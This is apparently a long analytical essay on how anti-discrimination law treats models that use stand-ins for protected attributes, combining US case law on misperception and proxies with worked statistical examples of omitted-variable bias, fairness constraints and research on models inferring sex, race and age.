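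The Fifth Circuit held that Rafiq could bring a claim based on his *own* national origin even though his harassers had named the wrong one. Flake counts this as a decision in favour of misperception claims, but it is narrower, because the court did not have to decide what would happen to a plaintiff like Butler. This narrowness may be why Mondaq (2019), a legal news service, could still write that no federal appeals court had ruled on "perceived-as" race claims under Title VII and that most district courts to consider them had rejected them. *Perceptions of Misperceived Race* likewise finds that a majority of federal courts try to establish the plaintiff's "actual race".

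Flake thinks *Abercrombie* settles, or should settle, the question of misperception, because if liability depends on motive and not on knowledge, an employer's accuracy is irrelevant. But the opinion refers to an individual's "actual religious practice", and its Sabbath example includes a condition about what the applicant actually needs. *Butler* is consistent with both readings. The Ohio Employer Law Blog's *"Perceived" national origin discrimination may not be illegal, but…* (2016) cites *Longoria v. Autoneum*, a September 2016 ruling from the same federal district as *Perkins*, to show that courts still differed from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces Title VII, which accepts misperception claims.

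The but-for test of causation also makes these claims harder to win. Suppose a man applies to the sales company as T. Reed and lists coaching a women's chess team. The sales manager assumes that Reed is a woman and rejects him for that reason. The manager would have made the same decision if Reed had been a woman, because it depended on the manager's belief about Reed's sex. A court that applies the test to the plaintiff's actual sex will therefore find no causation, even though this is a plain case of sex discrimination. Reed would do better under the motivating-factor clause, which requires "sex" to have been a motivating factor without specifying whose. Flake makes a similar point about religion and criticizes the courts rejecting these claims for not trying to reconcile the two provisions.

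Managers make this kind of mistake rarely enough that courts have been able to leave the question unsettled, but programs that infer attributes make it routinely. If a program assigns each of 1,000 applicants an 80% probability of being a woman, and its estimates are accurate, about 200 of them are men. A company that used the estimate against all 1,000 would treat them all identically and for the same reason, but under *Butler* only the women could sue.

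### Stand-ins chosen on purpose

In 1910 Oklahoma amended its constitution to require voters to pass a literacy test, but exempted anyone who had been entitled to vote on or before January 1, 1866, or who had lived in a foreign country at that time, and their descendants. The amendment did not mention race, and an election official could apply it without knowing a voter's race. But very few Black Americans could vote on January 1, 1866, four years before the Fifteenth Amendment forbade denying the vote because of race. In *Guinn v. United States* (1915), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down this "grandfather clause". It could find no reason for choosing that date except to bring back the exclusion that the Fifteenth Amendment was meant to end.

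The clause was an imperfect substitute for race, because a few northern states had allowed Black men to vote before 1866 and those men's descendants would have been exempt. The Court did not need a perfect match or an admission of intent from the drafters, because the date had no other plausible purpose.

Oklahoma tried again in 1916. It automatically registered everyone who had voted in 1914, when the grandfather clause was still in force, and gave most other citizens twelve days to register or lose the vote for good. The Court struck this down too, in *Lane v. Wilson* (1939), saying that the Fifteenth Amendment nullifies "sophisticated as well as simple-minded modes of discrimination". The state had used a record produced by a discriminatory rule as a qualification under a new one. A model trained on biased decisions can do something similar, even if nobody intends the result.

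In *Rice v. Cayetano* (2000), the Supreme Court considered a Hawaii law that allowed only descendants of people who lived on the islands in 1778 to vote for the trustees of a public agency. The state argued that this was not a racial category, partly because it left out many people of the same broad racial group. The Court answered that ancestry can be a "proxy" for race and was one here.

*McWright v. Alexander* (1992) is a standard illustration of the same idea in employment law. A federal employee who was unable to bear children said that her agency had refused her leave to care for an adopted baby, although it gave such leave to biological mothers. The Seventh Circuit allowed her disability claim to go ahead and said that an employer may not use a technically neutral classification to evade the ban on intentional discrimination. The court gave the example of a rule against grey hair,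 which would in effect be a rule against older workers because grey hair is so closely tied to age, even though a few young people have it.

The grey-hair example is an aside rather than a holding, because nobody in that case had grey hair. It is also ambiguous. If a model that scores video interviews learns to mark down grey-haired applicants, a plaintiff will quote the court's remark about fit, while the company will quote its remark about evasion and point out that nobody at the company was trying to evade anything.

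### When correlation is not enough

*Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins* (1993) is the company's best authority. A paper manufacturer fired Walter Biggins at 62, a few weeks before he would have completed the ten years of service that entitled him to a pension. A jury found age discrimination, and the appeals court upheld the verdict, relying heavily on evidence that the manufacturer had wanted to avoid paying the pension.

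The Supreme Court unanimously set that judgment aside. Justice O'Connor wrote that age and years of service tend to rise together but are "analytically distinct". A worker in his thirties may have been at a firm longer than a 60-year-old who joined last year, so an employer can take account of service while ignoring age. Firing Biggins to stop his pension from vesting would have violated the federal pension statute. It would not, on its own, have been age discrimination, because Congress passed the age statute to stop employers from assuming that older people are less productive, and a company trying to save money on a pension need not make that assumption.

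Under this reasoning, even a very strong correlation between a feature and a protected attribute doesn't by itself make a model's use of the feature disparate treatment. Suppose the sales company's model gives points for a recent degree. Most recent graduates are young, but some people graduate at 45, so a court could also call graduation date analytically distinct from age.

O'Connor added a qualification that people who cite the case for the company's side sometimes omit. An employer who targets workers with a certain pension status *because* he supposes they are likely to be older may be discriminating by age. Pension status would then be a proxy for age, in the sense that the employer believes the two are correlated and acts on that belief. If the sales manager added date of graduation to the model to get a younger team, *Hazen Paper* would support the applicants.

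The Supreme Court drew much the same distinction for ethnicity in *Hernandez v. New York* (1991). At a trial where some witnesses would testify in Spanish, the prosecutor used peremptory strikes to remove Latino jurors. Lawyers normally don't have to explain such strikes, but they may not base them on race. The prosecutor said he had struck two bilingual jurors because they looked away and hesitated when he asked whether they would accept the official interpreter's version of the testimony. The Court upheld the strikes six to three.

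The four justices in the plurality acknowledged that this criterion might well remove a disproportionate number of Latinos. They nevertheless called it race-neutral because it divided jurors by whether they seemed likely to defer to the interpreter, and either group could include both Latinos and others. A trial judge could still weigh the uneven effect as evidence when deciding whether the prosecutor was telling the truth. O'Connor, joined by Scalia, went further, writing that a strike does not violate the Equal Protection Clause unless it is based on race, "no matter how closely tied or significantly correlated to race" the explanation may be.

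In *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*, Banks, Charles and colleagues (2026) quote that sentence to support their view that AI systems will recreate racial categories from shopping habits, bank accounts and census tracts, and that courts would probably not call the result a racial classification. The Supreme Court, they argue, defines that term too formally. They think only disparate impact law is equipped to deal with the problem.

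They are probably right about constitutional challenges, but *Hernandez* is not quite as one-sided as the quotation suggests. O'Connor spoke for two justices. The plurality warned that in some communities courts might have to treat proficiency in a language as a surrogate for race, as they would skin colour, and that a policy of striking everyone who spoke a given language could be a pretext for discrimination. The case also concerned one prosecutor's assessment of how two prospective jurors had answered a question. It is harder to say that a model relies on something other than ethnicity when it adds together several hundred weak correlates of ethnicity.

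### What the *Cromartie* cases decided

The Supreme Court did not find in *Hunt v. Cromartie* (1999) that location had served as a proxy for race, although writers on proxies often cite the case for that finding. When the dispute came back two years later, the Court ruled for the state.

In 1997 North Carolina redrew its Twelfth Congressional District, a narrow strip from Charlotte to Greensboro and Winston-Salem, after the Supreme Court had rejected an earlier version as a racial gerrymander. About 47% of the new district's residents were Black. A district map contains only locations, not anyone's race, but under the Court's precedents it is subject to strict scrutiny if race was the predominant reason for the lines. White voters sued, showing that the boundary took in heavily Black precincts and left out whiter neighbouring ones where most registered voters were also Democrats. The state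 replied that the legislature had been looking for reliable Democrats. A three-judge court ruled for the challengers without a trial.

The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in 1999. Justice Thomas wrote that the challengers' evidence, taken together, tended to support an inference of racial motive, which may be the source of the popular description of the case. But the state had produced evidence for its political explanation, including an expert's analysis of the boundary, so there was a real dispute about motive and the lower court should have held a trial. Thomas added that a state may draw a district to favour a party even if its legislators know that the most loyal Democrats happen to be Black.

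After a trial, the lower court again found that race had predominated. In *Easley v. Cromartie* (2001), the Supreme Court reversed again, by five votes to four, holding that this finding was clearly wrong. Justice Breyer explained that party registration is a poor guide to how people vote. White voters registered as Democrats often voted Republican, while Black voters registered and voted Democratic between 95% and 97% of the time. A legislature looking for safe Democratic precincts would therefore choose heavily Black ones even if it cared only about party. The majority thought that the direct evidence that race had predominated, including an email in which a legislative aide reported having moved Greensboro's "Black community" into the district, was too weak to change the outcome.

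Breyer said that where race and party overlap this closely, challengers must show at least that the legislature could have achieved its political aims with a different map that was no worse by traditional standards and had significantly better racial balance. The Court softened this requirement in 2017, holding that such a map is only one way to prove the case. But in 2024 it told judges to draw an adverse inference against challengers who do not produce one.

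Neither *Cromartie* decision is authority for treating location as race, but they show what a court may ask for when a forbidden reason and a permitted one predict the same choice, as is usual with a model. The four dissenters in 2001 would have deferred to the trial court. Thomas, who wrote for them, also noted that a legislature that sorted voters by race cannot defend itself by saying it assumed that Black voters were reliable Democrats. In that case race is a proxy for party, rather than the reverse, and the law forbids that too.

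### A federal view of proxies in 2025

On July 29, 2025, the Office of the Attorney General issued *Guidance for Recipients of Federal Funding Regarding Unlawful Discrimination* (2025), a memorandum aimed mainly at diversity programmes. It has a section on "unlawful proxies", meaning ostensibly neutral criteria that an organisation intentionally uses as substitutes for race, sex or another protected characteristic. A criterion becomes legally problematic if the organisation selected it because it correlates with, replicates or substitutes for a protected characteristic, or if the organisation adopted it with the intent to advantage or disadvantage people based on such a characteristic.

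The examples include asking job applicants to show "cultural competence", recruiting in places chosen for their racial composition, and requiring diversity statements. A scholarship for first-generation students is acceptable if the university wants to help them, but suspect if it chose the criterion to admit more students of a particular race. Organisations that break the rules risk losing federal grants. The Attorney General advises organisations to write down legitimate reasons for any criterion that might correlate with a protected characteristic, and to check it for "proxy effects" before using it.

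The memorandum is the Justice Department's reading of the law and does not bind the courts. Its emphasis on purpose is conventional. Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, says that under the constitutional rule a feature is a proxy for sex only if somebody used it in order to select by sex, and traces this view to *Feeney*. The department applies the rule as strictly to organisations that want to help a disadvantaged group as to those that want to exclude one.

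The memorandum has little bearing on ordinary machine learning. A training program keeps a feature because it correlates with an outcome such as sales, not because it correlates with sex. Unless a person selected the feature for its link to sex, neither condition applies, however strong the link. A developer who removed postcode from a model in order to raise the approval rate for Black applicants would face more legal risk under the memorandum than one who left it in without thinking.

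### An inference that nobody made

The sales company could arrive at Anna's five-point deduction in several ways, and courts treat them differently. Suppose its software estimates each applicant's sex from the form, and the screener deducts five points for "probably female". After *Abercrombie*, the company can hardly object that it had only an estimate. The rule also refers to sex explicitly, so Anna may not even need to prove a motive. A claim would run into difficulty only if the software had guessed wrong, as it would have in Reed's case.

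If instead a manager chose women's clubs as a feature because it would screen out women, the courts would treat the company as using sex, since it used a stand-in for sex on purpose. The grandfather clause cases and the reservation in *Hazen Paper* both support this.

The hard case is a deduction that ordinary training produced. The company will say that club membership merely correlates with sex, as pension status does with age. Under current case law, that is a strong answer when the feature does not itself refer to sex. Anna's does, which gives her an argument that an applicant marked down for a postcode lacks. But in each case the company would cite, a person had some other reason for the choice. The paper company wanted to save money on a pension, the prosecutor was worried about an interpreter, and the legislators wanted a safe seat. The judges could decide whether that reason or the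 forbidden one had motivated the person. When no one chose the deduction, the company can say only that it improved the predictions, which would be just as true if it did so solely by revealing who was a woman.

*Abercrombie* does not settle this, because the Court expressly left open whether an employer must at least suspect what it is reacting to. If suspicion is required, a company whose staff never thought about sex has a defense, unless a court treats something inside the model as equivalent to Heather Cooke's suspicion. No judge in these cases had to consider whether to do so.

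## How can a model act on an attribute it is never given?

Heather Cooke inferred Samantha Elauf's religion from a headscarf. A model that isn't given an applicant's sex or religion still receives the rest of the application form, which often reveals them, wholly or in part. Training can make the model raise or lower an applicant's score based on that information, even if nobody at the company intends it.

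### When the other inputs reveal the attribute

Suppose the sales company uses sex openly, interviewing men who score 60 or more and women who score 65 or more. Write this rule as f(x, z), where x is everything else on the form and z is the applicant's sex. On legal advice the company deletes the sex field, but the form still asks whether to address the applicant as Mr or Ms. A programmer can write a short function g that reads the title and returns "man" or "woman", so that z = g(x). Wherever the old rule looked up z, the new one computes g(x):

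f̃(x) = f(x, g(x)).

The new rule takes only x as an input, so it satisfies treatment parity, but it makes the same decision as the old rule about every applicant. This is the strict form of redundant encoding, in which the other features together reveal the protected attribute completely. No programmer has to write g. If women sold less in the training data, for whatever reason, ordinary training will link the difference to the title.

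Lipton and colleagues argue that the rewritten rule should be "no less legally suspect" than the original. That is hard to dispute when a company rewrites its rule on purpose, since Oklahoma did much the same with its grandfather clause. They concede that strict redundancy is "unlikely" in practice but think the extreme case matters because it tests whether withholding an attribute deserves any legal credit. A reviewer for NIPS, the conference that accepted their paper, objected that a competent developer would check for redundancy before training. A check would certainly catch the title field, but it is less likely to catch a combination of twenty innocuous fields, and a company that never recorded anyone's sex has nothing to check against.

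Partial encoding is much more common, and it can still fully reveal the attribute for some individuals. Sharma gives the example of a yes-or-no feature that is "no" for everyone outside a group and "yes" for a few people inside it. Membership of a women's club is close to this. If 20 of 1,000 female applicants list such a club and none of 1,000 men do, guessing every applicant's sex from this field alone would be right about 51% of the time, barely better than chance. But the field reveals the sex of Anna and the 19 others with certainty. Sharma therefore proposes judging a feature by its most revealing value rather than its average, because one such value is enough for a model to treat a subgroup differently.

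### How a postcode takes on the weight of a group

If an attribute that helps explain past outcomes is left out of a model, ordinary training assigns part of the attribute's effect to the features correlated with it. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias.

Suppose the company has 1,000 past employees from each of two postcodes, Southside and Northside. Members of one ethnic group make up 80% of the Southside employees and 20% of the Northside employees. Managers gave members of this group the worst sales territories, which lowered each member's performance rating by 10 points. Where an employee lived did not itself affect the rating.

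| | Southside | Northside |
|---|---|---|
| Group members among 1,000 past employees | 800 | 200 |
| Rating of each group member | −10 | −10 |
| Rating of everyone else | 0 | 0 |
| Average rating, which is also the blind model's prediction | −8 | −2 |

A linear model given both ethnicity and postcode would give ethnicity a weight of −10 and postcode a weight of zero. A model given only postcode can do no better than predict the average for each postcode, so it gives living in Southside a weight of −10 × (0.8 − 0.2) = −6, although living there never affected anybody's rating.

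The errors are largest for people whose group is the minority in their postcode. The 200 Southside residents from outside the group get a prediction of −8, although people like them rated 0. The model is penalising them for their neighbours' ethnicity. The 200 group members in Northside get −2, although people like them rated −10, so they avoid most of the penalty attached to their own ethnicity. The 800 group members in Southside still lose 8 of the 10 points they would lose under a rule that used ethnicity openly.

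Žliobaitė (2017), in *Fairness-aware machine learning*, gives the general formula for a linear model with one legitimate feature x and one sensitive attribute s. Leaving out s changes the weight on x by

Δ = β · Cov(x, s) / Var(x),

where β is the effect of s on past outcomes. The fraction measures how closely the feature tracks the group, and in the postcode example it equals 0.6. Collecting more data does not help. The distortion disappears only if group membership had no effect on past outcomes (β = 0) or the feature is unrelated to the group.

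Žliobaitė illustrates this with ten imaginary workers. Each year of education adds 100 to a monthly base salary of 1,000, and immigrants earn 500 less than natives with the same education. A model that ignores ethnicity estimates a base salary of 602 and adds 128 for each year of education. Immigrants in this example tend to have less education, so overstating its value hurts them more. Žliobaitė concludes that removing the attribute is likely to amplify discrimination.

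Leaving out a protected attribute often removes a large part of its effect, while the rest passes through other features. In Žliobaitė's data, natives earn 760 more than immigrants on average, and differences in education account for 260 of that. A model trained on these salaries without immigrant status would set natives' pay about 333 higher on average. That gap is larger than the 260 that would result from rewarding education at its true rate, but much smaller than the 760 in the old salaries. In the postcode example, dropping ethnicity shrinks the average gap between the groups from 10 points to 3.6.

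Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices*, show that the problem does not depend on the model being linear. Let μ(x, d) be the most accurate price for a customer with ordinary features x and protected characteristic d. The most accurate price that ignores d is then

μ(x) = Σ μ(x, d) · P(d | x),

summed over the possible values of d. It is an average of the prices for each group, weighted by the chance that someone with these features belongs to that group. For Southside, 0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × 0 = −8. An insurer that guessed each customer's ethnicity and charged accordingly would arrive at the same price as an insurer that never thought about ethnicity and simply fitted the data well. The inference is, as Lindholm and colleagues put it, implicit. No part of the program has to calculate a probability of group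 membership for the prices to come out as if it had.

They propose using the same group weights for every customer, regardless of their other features. In the postcode example, if the groups had equal weights, everyone would get −5 and postcode would have no effect. Žliobaitė's similar remedy for linear models is to train with the sensitive attribute, then replace its term with a constant. Both methods need the attribute for at least some people in the training data.

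The same arithmetic can produce Anna's deduction. Suppose that women's sales are 10 points lower because they get poor territories, that half the workforce is female, and that club membership itself has no effect on sales. Everyone who lists a women's club is a woman, while about half of the others are. If nothing else on the form relates to sex, the model gives club membership a weight of −10 × (1 − 0.5) = −5. Anna's total prediction is the same as it would be from a model given everyone's sex, 10 points below that model's prediction for an equally qualified man. Women who don't list a women's club benefit from the missing field because the model averages them with men, but Anna does not.

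The effect is harder to show in real prices. *Algorithmic Fairness in Business Analytics* (2022) cites Amazon's same-day delivery service as a prominent example of leaving out race without solving the problem. Amazon said it had not used data on race when choosing where to offer the service. In *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, Huang and Hooker (2026) tested premiums quoted by 34 Illinois car insurers for statistical signs of an omitted variable. They related each insurer's premiums to local risk, then added an indicator for zip codes with large minority populations and checked whether the weight on risk changed. Colorado's insurance regulator has proposed a similar test.

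With the usual formula for statistical error, the test flagged none of the 34 insurers. Huang and Hooker argue that this formula is wrong for a pricing program, which always returns the same price for the same customer. After they corrected it, the shift was statistically significant for all 34 and exceeded their threshold for 16. Customers in minority zip codes also paid $34 to $158 more a year than those in white zip codes with comparable risk. Huang and Hooker call the results an illustration, not a definitive audit, because they had data on zip codes, not individual customers.

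A shifting weight is also not conclusive, because the training method can cause the shift. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) points out that some training methods spread weight across overlapping features. Ridge regression, a common method that penalises large weights, may give two such features a weight of 0.5 each when the model includes both, but give either one a weight of 1 when the model includes only that feature.

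### When the developer asks for equal outcomes

In the postcode example, the model used ethnic information because that information helped predict ratings. In a disparate learning process, such information can also help narrow the gap between groups, which the developer has made a goal of training. The most detailed critique of these processes comes from Lipton and colleagues, who start by asking what the most accurate way to narrow a gap would be if the law were no obstacle.

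Suppose again that the sales company's model recommends 300 of 1,000 men and 150 of 1,000 women. It estimates each applicant's probability of meeting the sales target and recommends everyone above 0.5. The company now wants 225 of each, so it has to drop 75 men and add 75 women. Reversing a recommendation for an applicant with probability p lowers the expected number of correct decisions by 2p − 1. The reduction is 0.8 for a man at 0.9, who would very likely have succeeded, but only 0.04 for a man at 0.52, who was almost as likely to fail as to succeed.

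The solution that loses the least accuracy is to drop the 75 men just above the line and add the 75 women just below it. This sets separate thresholds, perhaps 0.56 for men and 0.45 for women. Lipton and colleagues prove that, among all rules that accept given shares of each group, the most accurate one ranks people by probability within their own group and sets a threshold for each group. A rule that does not receive the attribute can match this accuracy only if it makes the same decisions. The proof assumes that the developer knows everyone's true probability of success, which no real company does.

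Separate thresholds for men and women require the company to know each applicant's sex at prediction time. Lohaus and colleagues point out that a 1991 amendment to Title VII prohibits different cutoff scores by sex on employment-related tests. A disparate learning process avoids openly setting two thresholds. But a model that cannot apply a different threshold to each sex has to adjust scores using features that differ between men and women.

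Lipton and colleagues illustrated this with 2,000 simulated job candidates, using 70% for training and the rest for testing. Past hiring depended only on work experience. Men averaged about 11 years and women about 5, so men got most of the jobs. The data also included hair length, which had no bearing on past hiring but averaged about 17 centimetres for women and 8 for men.

A model trained without any fairness constraint ignored hair length and hired on experience. It was 96% accurate, and women's hiring rate was 26% of men's. The researchers then applied the covariance constraint of Zafar and colleagues, which limits how far scores may vary with sex. The constrained model raised women's hiring rate to 105% of men's by favoring long hair, and its accuracy fell to 74%. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience whom the unconstrained model would have hired,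 and it hired several less experienced men with long hair whom the unconstrained model would have rejected.

The example is artificial, since few employers record hair length, but unlike the postcode example, it isolates the use of a feature purely as a proxy for sex. Once experience was taken into account, hair length did not help predict who would be hired, so it was of no use in ordinary training. It became useful only when the developer asked for equal hiring rates, and only because it helped to distinguish women from men. Lipton and colleagues add that this gives developers an incentive to collect features that reveal a protected attribute even if they do not help predict the outcome.

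Their other main test used 11 years of records from about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science at a large US university. Faculty had admitted men and women at nearly equal rates. To imitate biased past decisions, the researchers relabelled a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. They then trained two models on the altered records, one without a constraint and one with the constraint of Zafar and colleagues. Neither model was given gender at prediction time.

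The applicants' other data revealed little about gender. A separate model trained to predict gender from them achieved an AUC of 0.59. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen member of a group above a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The constraint, which was meant to undo bias against women, nevertheless changed decisions based on this weak information about gender. It switched 43 applicants from admission to rejection, including 5 women, each of whom had characteristics more typical of the male applicants, such as country of origin and field of interest.

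At the same accuracy, separate thresholds did slightly better here. They raised women's admission rate to 78.3% of men's, compared with 77.6% for the blind method and 71.4% with no constraint. With separate thresholds, the researchers could also bring the rates almost level by giving up less than one percentage point of accuracy, while the blind method could reach at most 77.6% on these data.

They repeated the comparison on five public datasets, with mixed results for the blind method. On customer records it raised the ratio between the two groups' rates from 49% to 84%, and on marketing data it reached parity. On census income data the ratio fell from 31% to 29%, and on credit card data both the ratio and the accuracy fell. Lipton and colleagues caution that some of these failures are specific to one algorithm. The size of the harm in any real system depends on the algorithm used, though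 the theorem about thresholds holds regardless.

Another conference, KDD, rejected the paper, and one of its reviewers thought the whole dispute came down to different definitions of disparate treatment. The reviewer was partly right, because the simulations show which applicants win and lose but cannot by themselves establish what a court should call that result. They do, however, undermine the idea that a model built this way cannot act on an applicant's sex because it is never given that information.

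Later mathematical work makes the connection explicit. *Statistical Guarantees for Fairness Aware Plug-In Algorithms* (2021) sets out a formula, due to Menon and Williamson, for the best decision rule when a developer wants similar acceptance rates but cannot use the attribute at prediction time. The formula starts with the estimated probability p that an applicant will succeed and adds a correction based on the estimated probability w that the applicant belongs to the group. With illustrative numbers, the sales company might interview anyone for whom

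(p − 0.5) + 0.2 × (w − 0.5) > 0.

A woman whose chance of meeting the target is 0.55, but whose form makes her look like a man (w = 0.1), gets a total of 0.05 − 0.08 = −0.03, and the company rejects her. A man whose chance is 0.45, but whose form makes him look like a woman (w = 0.9), gets −0.05 + 0.08 = 0.03 and an interview. The calculation doesn't use either applicant's actual sex. In this version of the method, the program estimates w as a separate step, so anyone can read the inference directly.

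Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, extended the result to numerical predictions such as salaries. They studied the best blind prediction that satisfies demographic parity, meaning that predictions have the same distribution in both groups. They proved that it depends on a person's features only through the ordinary prediction and a measure of how strongly the features point to one group or the other. They also proved that this blind prediction can reverse the order of two people in the same group, as happened to the short-haired women. Divol and Gaucher describe this as "indirectly implementing disparate treatment", using the term in its technical sense, for predictions that draw on the attribute, and not as a legal finding.

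These theorems describe ideal rules, and a trained model only approximates them. It can approximate them more closely when its inputs reveal more about the protected attribute. Lohaus and colleagues trained image classifiers for demographic parity and could recover sex from one network's internal state with 98% accuracy.

### How much the inputs reveal

Medical images can contain demographic information that radiologists struggle to see. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied CheXzero, a model that learned to read chest X-rays from images and their accompanying reports, without patients' demographic data as labels. The researchers froze the model and trained a simple classifier on its internal representation of each image. The classifier identified female patients with an AUC of 0.92, patients aged 18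 to 40 with 0.94 and Black patients with 0.78. Three radiologists, each with more than ten years of experience, did fairly well on sex but only marginally better than chance on race.

Other medical models reveal race even more clearly. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, reports AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99. *SHORTKIT-ML*, an April 2026 study of such representations, found that demographic signals persisted among patients with the same diagnosis, so differences in disease rates between groups may not fully explain them. But its detection methods agreed only moderately. In one dataset, an average of 3.6 of 10 methods detected sex, excluding three others that always raised a flag.

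Names are very informative about sex and much less so about age. In *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2025), researchers gave GPT models only the names of 263 users of the social network X. The models correctly identified gender 94% of the time, race or ethnicity 69%, age group 35%, and all three together 23%. If an employer deletes the sex field from a résumé but leaves the name, a model can often still infer the applicant's sex.

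Accuracy figures can overstate how well models infer protected attributes from ordinary prose. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026) reports that Claude, the only model that answered often enough to assess, identified authors' race from their posts with 79% accuracy. Guessing "White" every time would have been just as accurate, because 79% of the authors were White. Claude recognised 96% of the White authors and did no better than chance on the other groups.

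*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a case study of six leading language models, treats it as well established that such models can infer attributes from text. It examines how they misjudge an author's age, using writing that doesn't fit the usual association between formal prose and older writers. A model that relies on this association will take a teenager who writes formally for someone older. If it also acts on that judgment, the teenager is in the same position as the man whom the sales manager mistook for a woman.

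Asking a language model to guess someone's gender or race is also an unusual test, because a hiring model's user normally asks for a score. *DAIQ* (2025) prompted models to infer the gender and race of people who had written questions containing no demographic information. It counts any guess as overreach, since the question cannot support it, and says that explicit prompting brings out tendencies that might otherwise stay hidden. Whether a model guesses or refuses in such a test does not show whether it uses clues to gender or race when scoring a résumé.

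### From knowing to using

Being able to predict a protected attribute is different from using it to make a decision. A manager can recognise that an applicant is a woman without rejecting her because of her sex, and a model whose inputs reveal sex may not use it. A Stanford AI Lab blog post about discrimination law omits this distinction when it argues that models without protected attributes can still face disparate treatment claims because they can easily predict those attributes from other features.

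Predictability is an easy standard to meet. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) proved that whenever a model's acceptance rates differ enough between two groups, its inputs must predict group membership better than chance, because the model's own recommendations can serve as the guess. The sales company recommends 30% of men and 15% of women. Someone who guesses "man" for every recommended applicant and "woman" for everyone else will be wrong about 70% of the men and 15% of the women, an average error of 42.5%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. So whenever a model has a substantial disparate impact, its inputs can predict the protected attribute to some degree. If that were enough for disparate treatment, the two doctrines would largely be the same.

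*A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (2020) removed gender from the Adult dataset, a set of census records used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Accuracy and the gap between men and women hardly changed, and the survey suggests that the models had reconstructed gender from the other variables. They may have, but the result would be the same if the models had barely used the gender column before it was removed, and the gap came from differences in occupation or hours that predicted income among men and women alike.

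In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to separate whether a model encodes a patient characteristic from whether it uses it. Using 230,697 chest X-rays, they measured how well six models' internal representations revealed each of 24 patient characteristics. They then subtracted the part of the representation that tracked a given characteristic, trained a new classifier on what remained, and checked how much worse it was at detecting conditions such as pneumonia.

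Sex was the easiest characteristic to recover, with an AUC of 0.94, but removing it lowered diagnostic AUC by less than 0.001. Race had an AUC of 0.83, and removing it lowered diagnostic AUC by 0.0015. Heart failure was harder to recover, with an AUC of 0.77, but removing it lowered diagnostic AUC by 0.018, more than any other characteristic. Yang and colleagues had suggested that demographic information inside CheXzero might explain why it missed more disease in some groups. Kim and colleagues ran their test on CheXzero and found that, as in the other models, race was easy to recover and contributed little to the diagnoses.

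The method removes only linear information, and a more flexible classifier could still recover sex and race from what was left, with AUCs of 0.97 and 0.91. The characteristics ranked in the same order in a further test that removed some non-linear information, which makes the result more convincing. Training a new classifier after the removal shows whether a diagnosis needs the information, but the original classifier may have used it even if it wasn't needed.

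*Mitigating Algorithmic Bias in Cancer Site Classification Models*, a March 2026 study of pathology reports, found little overlap between the features that predicted a patient's race and those that predicted where the cancer had started. Removing the overlapping features changed performance for White, Black and Asian patients by at most 1.1 percentage points.

These results offer the sales company little reassurance. Kim and colleagues found that a model's dependence on a characteristic closely followed how strongly the characteristic was associated with the disease in question, as one would expect from the omitted-variable formula. Sex made little difference to the diagnoses because it was only weakly associated with them. In the company's records, sex was strongly associated with sales because managers had given women the poorer territories.

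Disparate treatment can also occur when the protected attribute is hard to infer from the data. The admissions data predicted gender with an AUC of only 0.59, far below what any of these X-ray models achieved for sex, but five women still lost their places because they resembled the men.

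## When does a correlated feature stand in for the attribute itself?

The hiring model marked down applicants from Southside because many past employees who lived there belonged to a group that managers had mistreated. Most people would probably say it used postcode as a stand-in for ethnicity. They would hesitate to say the same of years of experience, although experience also differs between groups. Almost every feature that helps predict job performance or loan repayment correlates to some degree with race, sex, age or disability, so a law against using correlated features would forbid nearly all prediction. Scholars have proposed several other ways to tell a proxy from an ordinary predictor.

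### The same model for two different reasons

We can apply these tests to two cases in which the same model works for different reasons. In the original example, 80% of Southside's past employees and 20% of Northside's belonged to the group, and ratings differed only because managers gave group members poor territories. The model predicted −8 for Southside and −2 for Northside.

Now suppose that managers assigned territories fairly, but Southside's buses are so unreliable that everyone who lives there misses appointments and loses 6 points, whatever their ethnicity. Every employee in both postcodes loses another 2 points because of a weak market. The averages are again −8 and −2, so training produces the same model. A mixture of unfair assignments and unreliable buses can also produce it.

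| | Poor territories | Poor buses | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of belonging to the group | −10 | 0 | −5 |
| Effect of living in Southside | 0 | −6 | −3 |
| Effect on everyone | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| Weight on Southside in a model without ethnicity | −6 | −6 | −6 |
| Weight on Southside after adding ethnicity | 0 | −6 | −3 |

In the bus case, the model may still have an unlawful disparate impact. But it is harder to say that the model treats Southside applicants as members of an ethnic group, because ethnicity does not explain why the model predicts well.

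### Correlation, use and intention

Michael Carl Tschantz's *What is Proxy Discrimination?* collects the definitions researchers have used and breaks them into parts. The most basic part is capacity, or how accurately a feature reveals the attribute. Some writers call a feature a proxy on that basis alone. Tschantz's counterexample is a genetic test for the variant that causes sickle-cell anaemia. The variant is associated with race, so the result reveals something about a patient's race. But a model that uses the result to predict the disease is using the cause of the disease, so it would be odd to call the result a proxy for race, however strong the correlation.

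A feature's capacity to stand in for an attribute also depends on the population. A feature might have no correlation with an attribute across Georgia but a strong one in Atlanta, and a hiring tool might be sold worldwide but have most of its users in Atlanta. The feature's capacity depends on the model's other inputs too. The language a person speaks at home is a much better clue to whether they are an immigrant when the model also has their country of residence as an input.

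Stricter definitions require the model to use what the feature reveals about the attribute. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) looks inside a model for an intermediate calculation that perfectly predicts the protected attribute and also affects the output. This catches combinations of fields that look innocent separately. But the calculation may affect the output for a reason unrelated to the attribute. Tschantz imagines a gym with separate locker rooms for men and women, and a model that predicts which exit a member will want to be picked up from. The member's locker room reveals their sex, but it presumably affects the prediction only because it is closer to one of the exits.

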